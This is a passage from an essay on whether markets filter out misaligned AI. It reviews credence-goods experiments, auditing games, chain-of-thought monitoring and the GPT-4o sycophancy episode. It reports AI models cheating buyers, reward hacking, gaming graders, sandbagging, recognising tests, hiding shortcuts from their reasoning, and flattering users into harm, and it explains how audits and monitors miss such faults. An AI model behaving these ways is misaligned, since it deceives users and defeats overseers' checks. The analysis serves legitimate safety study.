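| Competition | 73%, 13% | 53%, 34% | 0%, 92% |
| Reputation and competition | 64%, 14% | 36%, 46% | 0%, 96% |

Without either rule, reputation and competition did not improve the treatment that buyers received. The differences in undertreatment in that column are small enough to be chance. Reputation did reduce overcharging, from 88 to 62 percent of the cases where it was possible. It also led more buyers to trade, which was not always good for them, because sellers undertreated them as often as before. Competition cut the average price from about 7.1 to 5.4, but buyers still earned less than they would have by staying out of the market.

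Buyers did react to failed treatments. In markets without liability and with assigned, anonymous sellers, 57 percent traded again after a treatment that worked, but only 32 percent after one that failed. The filtering argument relies on this kind of response. But buyers could not tell which sellers had cheated them, so their leaving punished honest and dishonest sellers alike.

In theory, verifiability should have worked, because buyers should prefer sellers who profit equally from both treatments. A seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 point on either, and so gains nothing by supplying the wrong one. In practice, sellers who faced no competition set equal profits only about 4 percent of the time, and nearly always made the cheap treatment more profitable.

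Combining verifiability with competition and reputation worked better, raising efficiency from 16 to 46 percent. This is moderately encouraging for AI, since customers can often inspect a log of what an agent did and can choose another product. But sellers in those markets still undertreated more than a third of the serious problems.

Under the liability rule, the software did not let sellers undertreat anyone. Buyers then wanted to trade, and the market reached 72 to 96 percent efficiency. Sellers still overcharged, and buyers with an assigned seller paid somewhat more than they did without the rule, but buyers were still much better off.

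Even in the market with no protection, 27 percent of sellers supplied the right treatment in all 16 rounds. About as many supplied the cheap treatment every time and charged the high price for it.

### Later experiments with people

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) repeated the game online with about 300 buyers and 300 sellers, who each made one decision under each rule. Liability helped again, raising the share of buyers who traded from about 65 percent to nearly 80, and verifiability again made no difference. But these sellers were much more honest. Only 15 to 20 percent chose to overcharge, although they would never meet the buyer again.

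The evidence on competition is more mixed. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) found significantly more fraud when sellers competed on price than when the experimenters fixed prices. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a survey of the field, gives two reasons. Under price competition, buyers more often went back to sellers who had undertreated them, and low prices made a good reputation less valuable. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts the second effect, since a seller with thin profits has little to lose.

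Real garages behaved differently in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015), which used results from undercover visits by the German Automobile Association. It found that garages facing more competition had less incentive to overcharge, while those in financial trouble or with little concern for their reputation overcharged more. But Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists. Fifty recommended treatment anyway, and the study found no effect from having many other dentists nearby.

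Sellers seem to cheat more when someone else pays the customer's bill. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that taxi drivers in Athens overcharged 37 percent of passengers who said their employer would reimburse them, and 20 percent of the others. In Austria, computer repair shops charged over 80 percent more when they believed an insurer was paying. Companies buy a great deal of AI for employees who never see the bill.

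Most versions of the game assume that the seller knows exactly what the buyer needs. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Serving Consumers in an Uncertain World* (2023), an experiment with 576 participants. When the seller's diagnosis was right only 70 percent of the time, sellers supplied the appropriate treatment less often and buyers were less willing to trade. AI developers may be in this position, because they often do not know whether their product has a hidden fault. Penalties for concealing a fault give a developer no reason to look for one, though penalties for the harm itself might.

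### AI models as sellers

Erlei also had an AI model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, play the seller. When told to maximise the seller's earnings, it cheated whenever the rules allowed, and it still cheated often when given no goal. Human buyers were somewhat wary of it. With no protective rule, 44 percent were willing to trade with it, compared with 66 percent for human sellers. Under liability, buyers were equally willing to trade with either.

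Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers for 16 rounds and compared the results with those of the students in 2011. In the competitive market with anonymous sellers, the students had undertreated 73 percent of serious problems, while GPT-5.1, given no stated goal, undertreated almost 100 percent. When buyers could recognise sellers, GPT-5.1 still undertreated 87 percent. The AI buyers did little to discipline the sellers because they looked mainly at prices and traded once prices had fallen far enough.

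Sellers instructed in a single sentence to care only about fairness, or only about the combined earnings of buyer and seller, undertreated just 2 to 6 percent of serious problems when there was no protective rule. The sellers that tried to maximise combined earnings attracted nearly every buyer, but they set their prices so low that they lost money. Real firms that did this would go bankrupt, so selection would favour sellers that cheat.

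These results do not show that AI models are dishonest by nature. A seller that cheats because its owner told it to make money is aligned with its owner, though not with the buyer. Even the models with no stated goal were told to "find a strategy to play this game", which may have suggested that cheating was a legitimate move. Both models are old, and newer ones might behave differently.

Another of Erlei's experiments supports the filtering argument. Human sellers could delegate their decisions to an AI model and choose its goal. When buyers could see these goals, sellers whose AI was set to benefit both buyer and seller easily won customers from sellers with selfish AIs and from sellers who made their own decisions. The market became very efficient without any protective rule. When the goals were secret, the gain disappeared. However, the experiment guaranteed that the AI had received the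 instruction buyers saw. A developer can also publish its instructions to a model, but a misaligned system may not follow them.

### From the laboratory to real markets

Dulleck and colleagues could change one rule in their laboratory markets and keep everything else the same, so it is fairly safe to conclude that liability, rather than some difference between buyers, made those markets work. The same comparison is hardly ever possible with real products. With asbestos, for example, lawsuits, new medical evidence and workplace rules all arrived within a few years of each other.

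The experiments are much less useful for predicting how often sellers will cheat. The cheating rate varied widely between the 2011 students, Erlei's online participants and the AI models, even though they all played the same underlying game. The students also played for an average of 14 euros, with no brand to protect and no fear of prison.

In some ways the laboratory experiments understated how well markets protect buyers, since real customers can read reviews. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Erlei, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter found that online ratings improved outcomes for people who needed a computer repaired, though looking up the fault themselves did not. But making information public may not be enough. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that showing buyers how sellers had treated everyone did not necessarily reduce fraud in Mimra and colleagues'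 experiment.

In other ways the experiment was too easy a test. A cheated buyer with a serious problem found out within minutes, while a shipyard worker might have waited 40 years and a Volkswagen owner might never have known. The laboratory buyer also bore the loss personally and, unlike a subpostmaster, could stop trading without penalty. If markets do badly when failures are this quick and obvious, they are unlikely to do better when failures are slow and hidden, unless someone outside the sale investigates.

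The experiment also enforced liability perfectly, which no court can do. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give the example of a car that works when the owner collects it but has the same fault a few weeks later. The garage may have skimped on the repair, or something else may have caused the fault since. A company whose AI-written software fails after a year would have the same argument with the AI's developer, who could blame the company's instructions, the programmer who approved the code, or changes people had made to it since.

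## Can buyers or developers detect subtle misalignment?

An AI developer may not know about a fault in its own product, whereas a garage that skimps on a repair knows it has done so. The developer trains a model on examples and rewards instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and then has to find out how the model behaves. Subtle misalignment could therefore make the model a credence good for its developer as well as its buyer. The threat of losing customers gives the developer a reason to look for faults, but it cannot fix those it fails to find.

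Developers can at least look in more places than their customers can:

| Evidence | Typical customer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers and finished work | Yes | Yes |
| The full reasoning it writes before answering | Often only a summary | Yes |
| Activity inside the model | Only if the developer publishes the model | Yes |
| Training data and earlier versions | Rarely | Yes |

Google once showed some customers the full written reasoning (or "chain of thought") of its Gemini models, and VentureBeat reported that programmers used it to trace wrong answers to their source. When Google removed it, some of them called the change a "massive regression".

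### Faults that developers have reduced

After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, programmers complained that it sometimes wrote code to pass particular tests instead of solving the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, lists reward hacking among the behaviours the company evaluated. In May, Anthropic said the new models were 65 percent less likely to take shortcuts on tasks that invite them. This fits the filtering argument, since customers noticed a fault and the developer was selling a better product within three months. But the new models still took shortcuts on those tasks about a third as often as the old one, and Zhao and colleagues still found hidden shortcuts in much stronger models in 2026.

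Once someone can measure a fault, reducing it may now take little effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and checked the score before trying again. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours.

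The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that stood up to a mistaken user 40 percent of the time before training and 70 percent afterwards would have closed half the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests per fault and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent gained nothing by mastering two tests and ignoring a third.

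The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers tackled. That comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

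An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a two-day search by five of them would cost less than $1,000, plus the cost of computers for training. At that price the alignment tax on a known, measurable fault is tiny, and a rival could easily afford to offer a better-aligned product. The method also showed promise on an unfinished version of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, raised that version's score in an alignment audit to 65 percent in about 60 hours. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

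But when the agents worked towards only one test, their improvements did not generalize. A developer that responds to bad publicity about a single test could make the same mistake and sell a model that passes the test but still has the fault.

The agents also had nothing to work towards if no test existed, and Chen and colleagues name new and rare faults as a weakness of their approach. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) gives an example of a trait that escaped notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide things. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because no test for it existed yet.

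A developer that hands alignment research to AI also has to trust the results. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even without cheating, the research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems spot, leaving the developer confident in a model that is still misaligned. Some models may also be poor at the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, mentions a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

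### Searching for planted faults

Nobody can count the hidden faults that testers miss in real products, so researchers study detection with auditing games. One group trains a fault into a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In the best-known auditing game, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to give the answers it predicted its automated graders would score highly, whether or not those answers suited the user. They made up the graders' preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes, and the model added chocolate where it did not belong. They also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with it. Three could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective.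 The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, much as a customer can, and did not find it.

One failure by one team is weak evidence, but later audits also often failed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent audit 56 models, each with one of 14 planted faults, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The agent could make ten guesses per audit, and only one had to be right. Using conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best extra tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22 percent.

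Tools for examining the models' internal activity did worse than the best tools that used only the models' outputs. The success of Marks's teams does not necessarily contradict this result, because those teams could also search the training data, and the agent could not.

Ordinary conversation reliably exposed models that flattered users or promoted themselves, but rarely exposed a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. A commercial system that treated reviewers better than customers would be similarly hard to catch, because the reviewers would have nothing to compare their own experience with.

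At these success rates, a clean audit should reassure a buyer only slightly. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a system has a hidden fault, and orders an audit that would find such a fault 35.5 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault is still

(0.2 × 0.645) / (0.2 × 0.645 + 0.8) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percent. With the best tool it would be about 10 percent.

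Some faults are even harder to detect, such as the one described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which studies models with a planted loyalty to one particular beneficiary. Auditors who could see only the models' outputs never detected the loyalty without knowing whom it served, and seldom did when they knew. A customer would not know what to look for, so a model with this kind of fault is a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. A developer has a better chance of finding the fault, but mainly if it has some idea of what might have gone wrong.

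Auditors can also raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. The auditors had 160 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging. They missed one of the two and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging, so they got one out of five right. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, slightly fewer than coin tosses would get on average. If real audits raised this many false alarms, customers who acted on them would abandon honest developers along with dishonest ones, as buyers did in the laboratory market for credence goods.

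Sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to bring out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so improvement after training was not a reliable sign of sandbagging. A developer can therefore sometimes fix a fault without knowing whether the model has it.

Tests with planted faults may overstate or understate how well auditors can find natural ones. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a rival team was trying to fool the auditors, so faults that arise by accident may be easier to find. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a narrow fault trained into a model may leave clearer traces inside it than one that emerges more diffusely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates tools for explaining models' behaviour, also describes it as unclear whether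 success with planted faults carries over to natural ones.

Developers probably have a better chance of detecting faults they already understand. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and describes detectors that pick it up as the model works. A customer who can use a model only through its developer's website cannot install such a detector, but could ask the developer to run one and publish the results.

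### Recognising a test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to recognise an emissions test, but an AI model can learn to do something similar in training. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models learned to behave safely in situations that resembled tests and unsafely in ones that resembled the real world. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which leading models that had not been set up this way also behaved differently under evaluation.

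Suppose a fault appears in a share f of real tasks, and the model recognises a share r of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will then see the fault in a share

f × (1 − r)

of their tests. If the fault affects 10 percent of real tasks and the model recognises 90 percent of tests, the testers will see it 1 percent of the time. Customers will meet it ten times as often as the test results suggest.

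Models also make the opposite mistake and take real situations for tests. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Google's Gemini 3 did this frequently. A model that always suspected a test might behave well everywhere, which would benefit its customers. But it might also treat real consequences as imaginary, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into other organisations' systems.

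Customers have an advantage over testers because they give models real work. A model that behaves well only in tests will misbehave when customers use it, and they can report the misbehavior if they can see what the model did. Developers can get some of the same benefit by watching their models at work. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) reports that Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the grading system, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, but about a quarter reported the cheating, a check that a customer with a single agent doesn't have.

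### Reading a model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning often reveals misbehavior that its finished work doesn't show. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research on models that cheated by ending tests early. An automated monitor that saw only the models' actions caught 60 percent of the cheating, while one that also read their reasoning caught 95 percent. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model expressed its bias and how often an auditor without access to its internals identified that bias.

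*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that appeared to be working but broke an explicit rule when a software tool returned something unexpected, and hid this from the user. The agent had recognised both the rule and a way to comply with it in its reasoning, but a user who saw only the reply would have had no reason to complain.

A model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence of how it reached its answer, even when nobody has interfered with that reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models on questions that contained hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

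Google found by accident that training can remove much of this evidence. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, unconnected with any model on sale, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. In the results Cheng quotes, terms related to hacking became 61 percent rarer during training, while features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more common. Anyone counting only the terms would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

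Suppose those figures mean that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 by the end. The number it kept quiet about would then have risen from 11 to 46:

100 × 0.112 ≈ 11

126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because a solution can look like a hack without being one.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

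Even if developers avoid this mistake, their models' written reasoning may become less informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how well models can solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Both abilities make the reasoning less informative. Better basic training improves the first, and later stages of training can improve the second. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, in which case developers would lose part of their advantage over customers.

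### Can customers' complaints reward hiding?

Customers put pressure on developers too, and they can complain only about faults they notice. If a coding assistant takes shortcuts in a share s of its jobs, and customers notice a share v of those shortcuts, they will have something to complain about in a share

c = s × v

of all jobs. A developer can halve c by making shortcuts half as common or half as noticeable, and its customers will be equally pleased either way.

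Market selection can favor hidden misalignment even when no one intends to deceive. Suppose a developer tries two training methods on an assistant that takes shortcuts in 20 percent of its jobs. The first method cuts that to 12 percent, and trial customers notice half of the shortcuts, so they complain about 6 percent of jobs. The second method leaves the rate at 20 percent but makes the shortcuts harder to notice. Customers notice only a quarter of them, so they complain about 5 percent of jobs. A developer that picks the version with fewer complaints will release the second one.

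Customers mostly cannot see a model's full reasoning, but *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* suggests that this only partly protects the reasoning from such pressure. The experimenters trained a small model to solve puzzles and penalized a particular word only in its final answers, but this kind of penalty can also change the reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to an innocent-looking answer, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning that came before it.

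The comparison with Google's penalty has limits, though. A training run repeatedly and automatically adjusts a model towards whatever earns a reward, whereas complaints go to people, who can look for the cause of a fault and correct it, as Anthropic apparently did with Claude's shortcuts. Complaints also arrive slowly, and a developer releases only a few models a year, so customers have far fewer chances to select for a well-hidden fault. Developers also now know about the danger and can measure s directly with tests that aren't used in training.

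The comparison fits better when developers feed customers' reactions directly into training, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings before the flattering ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025. The adjustment is then automatic, and it favours whatever customers like at the time.

No one seems to have measured how often commercial pressure has hidden a fault instead of removing it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate which pressures make a trait more common during training. Doing the same for pressure from customers would require separate figures for s and v, and complaints show only s multiplied by v.

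### Would anyone deploy a system with hidden aims?

Some researchers worry less about hidden shortcuts, which waste a customer's money, than about systems that would hide an ambition to gain power over people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives a six-step argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. In one step, he claims that it will be much harder to build highly capable systems that make plans, understand how power works and never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would, but are still "superficially attractive to deploy". He gave this step a 40 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones were. He put the whole argument at about 5 percent, and later raised that to more than 10 percent.

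Carlsmith's standard is demanding because it covers every situation that a system meets in use. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. A developer that tests it in 100,000 conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the problem even once:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

If a problem occurs in one of every million conversations and customers have ten million conversations with the model every day, it will occur about ten times a day. Nearly every customer will be satisfied, and the model will look like a good product until the first serious accident. Whether buyers can then correct their mistake depends on how much damage the accident does.

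Belrose and Pope reply that training is unlikely to produce hidden aims, since they do nothing to improve a model's performance. The audits are evidence that hidden faults are hard to find, but researchers put those faults into the models on purpose, so the audits provide little evidence of how often training produces them. Google's accident is more relevant, since nobody meant to teach the model to keep quiet. Yet the model was keeping quiet about something that earned it a reward, so the episode is consistent with Belrose and Pope's view that training discards whatever is useless. A general habit of pursuing scores by whatever means work would be useful, so training could well keep it.

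Another reply is that no current system has shown coherent long-term aims. In a May 2026 report cited by 80,000 Hours, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, noted that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of a system trying to undermine human control or seek long-term power, even though some watch for it. The attack on Hugging Face is consistent with this, since OpenAI's models seem to have been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. 80,000 Hours is not much reassured, because such aims might not appear until systems are more advanced, and might then be harder to detect.

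A few models have begun to reason about consequences beyond their immediate task. OpenAI describes an internal model that sometimes considered, during training, how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, or asked OpenAI to exclude its outputs from training. This looks more like conscientiousness than ambition, but a model with worse aims could use the same kind of reasoning to protect those aims.

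For most buyers, hidden shortcuts are currently a bigger concern than long-term aims, because a model can take one without planning beyond the end of the job. METR found that AI systems in test environments were more likely to cheat on harder tasks, and customers are least able to check the results of those tasks.

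## Do users prefer better-aligned AI when they can compare?

Buyers can see flattery in a model's responses, whereas they rarely see a hidden shortcut. Sycophancy therefore tests a different premise of the filtering argument, that buyers who can see a fault dislike it enough to leave. Probably the best-documented case is GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. Users pushed OpenAI into withdrawing a flattering version of it in April 2025 and into bringing back GPT-4o itself in August.

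### A flattering update

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and trained it partly on users' preferences. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima, describes how researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates. People inside the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025.

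The April 2025 update relied even more on users' reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, or ways of scoring an answer, and that the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

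A modest shift in weight can be enough to do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the frank answer wins:

frank: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4

flattering: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6

If the main signal counts for only 60 percent of the total, the flattering answer scores 7.2 and the other answer scores 6.8. Training will then make flattery more common, although nobody asked for it.

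OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and tried the best few in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares their reactions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to praise users and keep them talking. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release, though Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI trusted the user data and finished releasing HH on 25 April.

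Users complained right away. One asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it answered that the idea "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Customers complained that the product was sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it in less than a week without a lawsuit or a new law. This roughly matches the filtering argument's prediction. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases that had such faults, even if their A/B test results looked good.

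However, users in the A/B test had liked the same model. The users who posted screenshots mocking it may have been different people, since they were not a random sample. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week and that one default personality could not suit them all. Users may also enjoy flattery in a single answer but find it ridiculous when it appears in every one.

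After users complained, OpenAI removed only the most obvious flattery. It restored the version from late March, which was also sycophantic. That version was one of "the last couple of" updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said made ChatGPT too sycophantic. But it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains, so customers who wanted them had to accept the flattery too.

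### What the averages hid

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and persuaded a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Some of these people might have become ill anyway, but the chatbot agreed with their delusions when a friend might have objected.

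An A/B test is bad at detecting harm like this. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. In a test on 100,000 users, that would be 70 people, and an update that doubled the number to 140 would hardly change the average rating.

A test that measures how often people return can count harm as success. Someone who spends hours a day discussing a delusion with ChatGPT would look like an unusually satisfied customer. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that the chatbot made them unhappy, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more.

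### Users who wanted the old model back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems. The blogger Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave ordinary users no notice before removing the older models.

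Many users were furious. They had relied on the old models as therapists, friends and romantic partners, according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). *'We Hear You': OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions. Within days, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers.

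Some of these customers wanted something other than flattery. The software that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer each question broke down for part of the launch, and Willison quotes Altman's admission that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some subscribers also told OpenAI that they needed more time to move creative work to the new model. These complaints make the protest weaker evidence that users prefer sycophancy, though many users clearly missed how GPT-4o had made them feel.

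For the next six months, paying customers could use either model, which made the comparison fairer. When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people, while the Wall Street Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands.

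The 0.1 percent figure understates demand for the more sycophantic model, because only customers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in twenty was paying, then 0.1 percent of all users was 2 percent of those who had the choice. This is still a small minority, which suggests that most people will accept a less flattering model if it is the default and works well.

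The model that GPT-4o lost to was also friendlier than the one users had rejected in August. OpenAI says that users' complaints directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company was under more competitive pressure than ever and that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, but OpenAI had already struggled to build one like that, and competition was now pushing it to try again.

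OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although more than 20,000 people had signed petitions against it. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. A California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing involving ChatGPT users, and the plaintiffs' lawyers claimed some credit for OpenAI's decision to retire the model. Developers could still build products on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

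| | April 2025 update | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First credible evidence of the fault | Before release (OpenAI's own testers) | March–April 2025 |
| General recognition | 25–27 April 2025 | Summer 2025 |
| End of use | 29 April 2025 | August 2025 as the default; February 2026 in ChatGPT |
| Who ended it | OpenAI, after users complained | OpenAI, during lawsuits and despite users' protests |
| Persistence | Less than a week | About ten months |

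Ten months is very short compared with how long leaded gasoline and asbestos stayed in use. But customer complaints were the main reason for only the first withdrawal, and the most committed customers opposed the second.

Courts have since become a larger source of pressure. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, mainly over safety claims they say were unfounded. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. If the states are right, sycophancy was attracting customers, so the market was rewarding this fault, contrary to the filtering argument.

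### An experiment on flattery

GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed in many ways besides flattery, so customers' choices between them don't show the effect of flattery alone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues isolated that effect with controlled experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026).

They first measured how common the behaviour was. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time. Across a wider set of questions, the models endorsed people's actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

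Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was sycophantic in half of the conditions and franker in the other half.

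Participants who had discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than the other participants did. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received frank advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery.

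Yet people liked the flattering advice better. They rated it 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted its source 6 to 9 percent more. They also rated themselves 13 percent more likely to come back with similar questions. (This is a difference in average ratings, so it doesn't mean 13 percent more customers.)

Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They could read all of its advice, but they could not tell that it would have sided with them whatever they had done. Sycophancy is therefore partly a credence quality. Users mocked the April update because its praise was absurd, but they may not recognise more plausible praise as flattery.

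Each participant saw only one kind of advice, so the experiments did not quite test choice. Someone who read both replies side by side might notice the flattery and prefer the frank one. Participants also only said that they would return, and a week later some might have regretted not apologizing. OpenAI's A/B test partly addresses this limitation because it measured whether people actually came back, and its result was in the same direction.

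A more serious limitation is that the replies either endorsed or criticised the user. A person who prefers a flatterer to a critic might like a tactful adviser better than either. Cheng and colleagues had considered including neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. They also gave some replies a warmer, more human tone, which did not significantly change people's quality ratings or willingness to return. If that holds over months of use, OpenAI's friendliness settings may not fully replace what GPT-4o's admirers valued.

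Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy. Their evidence supports this for personal advice, where nobody checks whether the answers are right. The conclusion is less clear for work with a measurable result. A programmer may like it when an assistant approves a bad design, but will also have to deal with the software when it fails.

### Training a model to win customers

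Developers could make the problem worse by training models directly on what sells. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with simulated audiences. (The title refers to an essay that uses the god Moloch as a symbol of competition that leaves everyone worse off.) For sales, the procedure had five steps:

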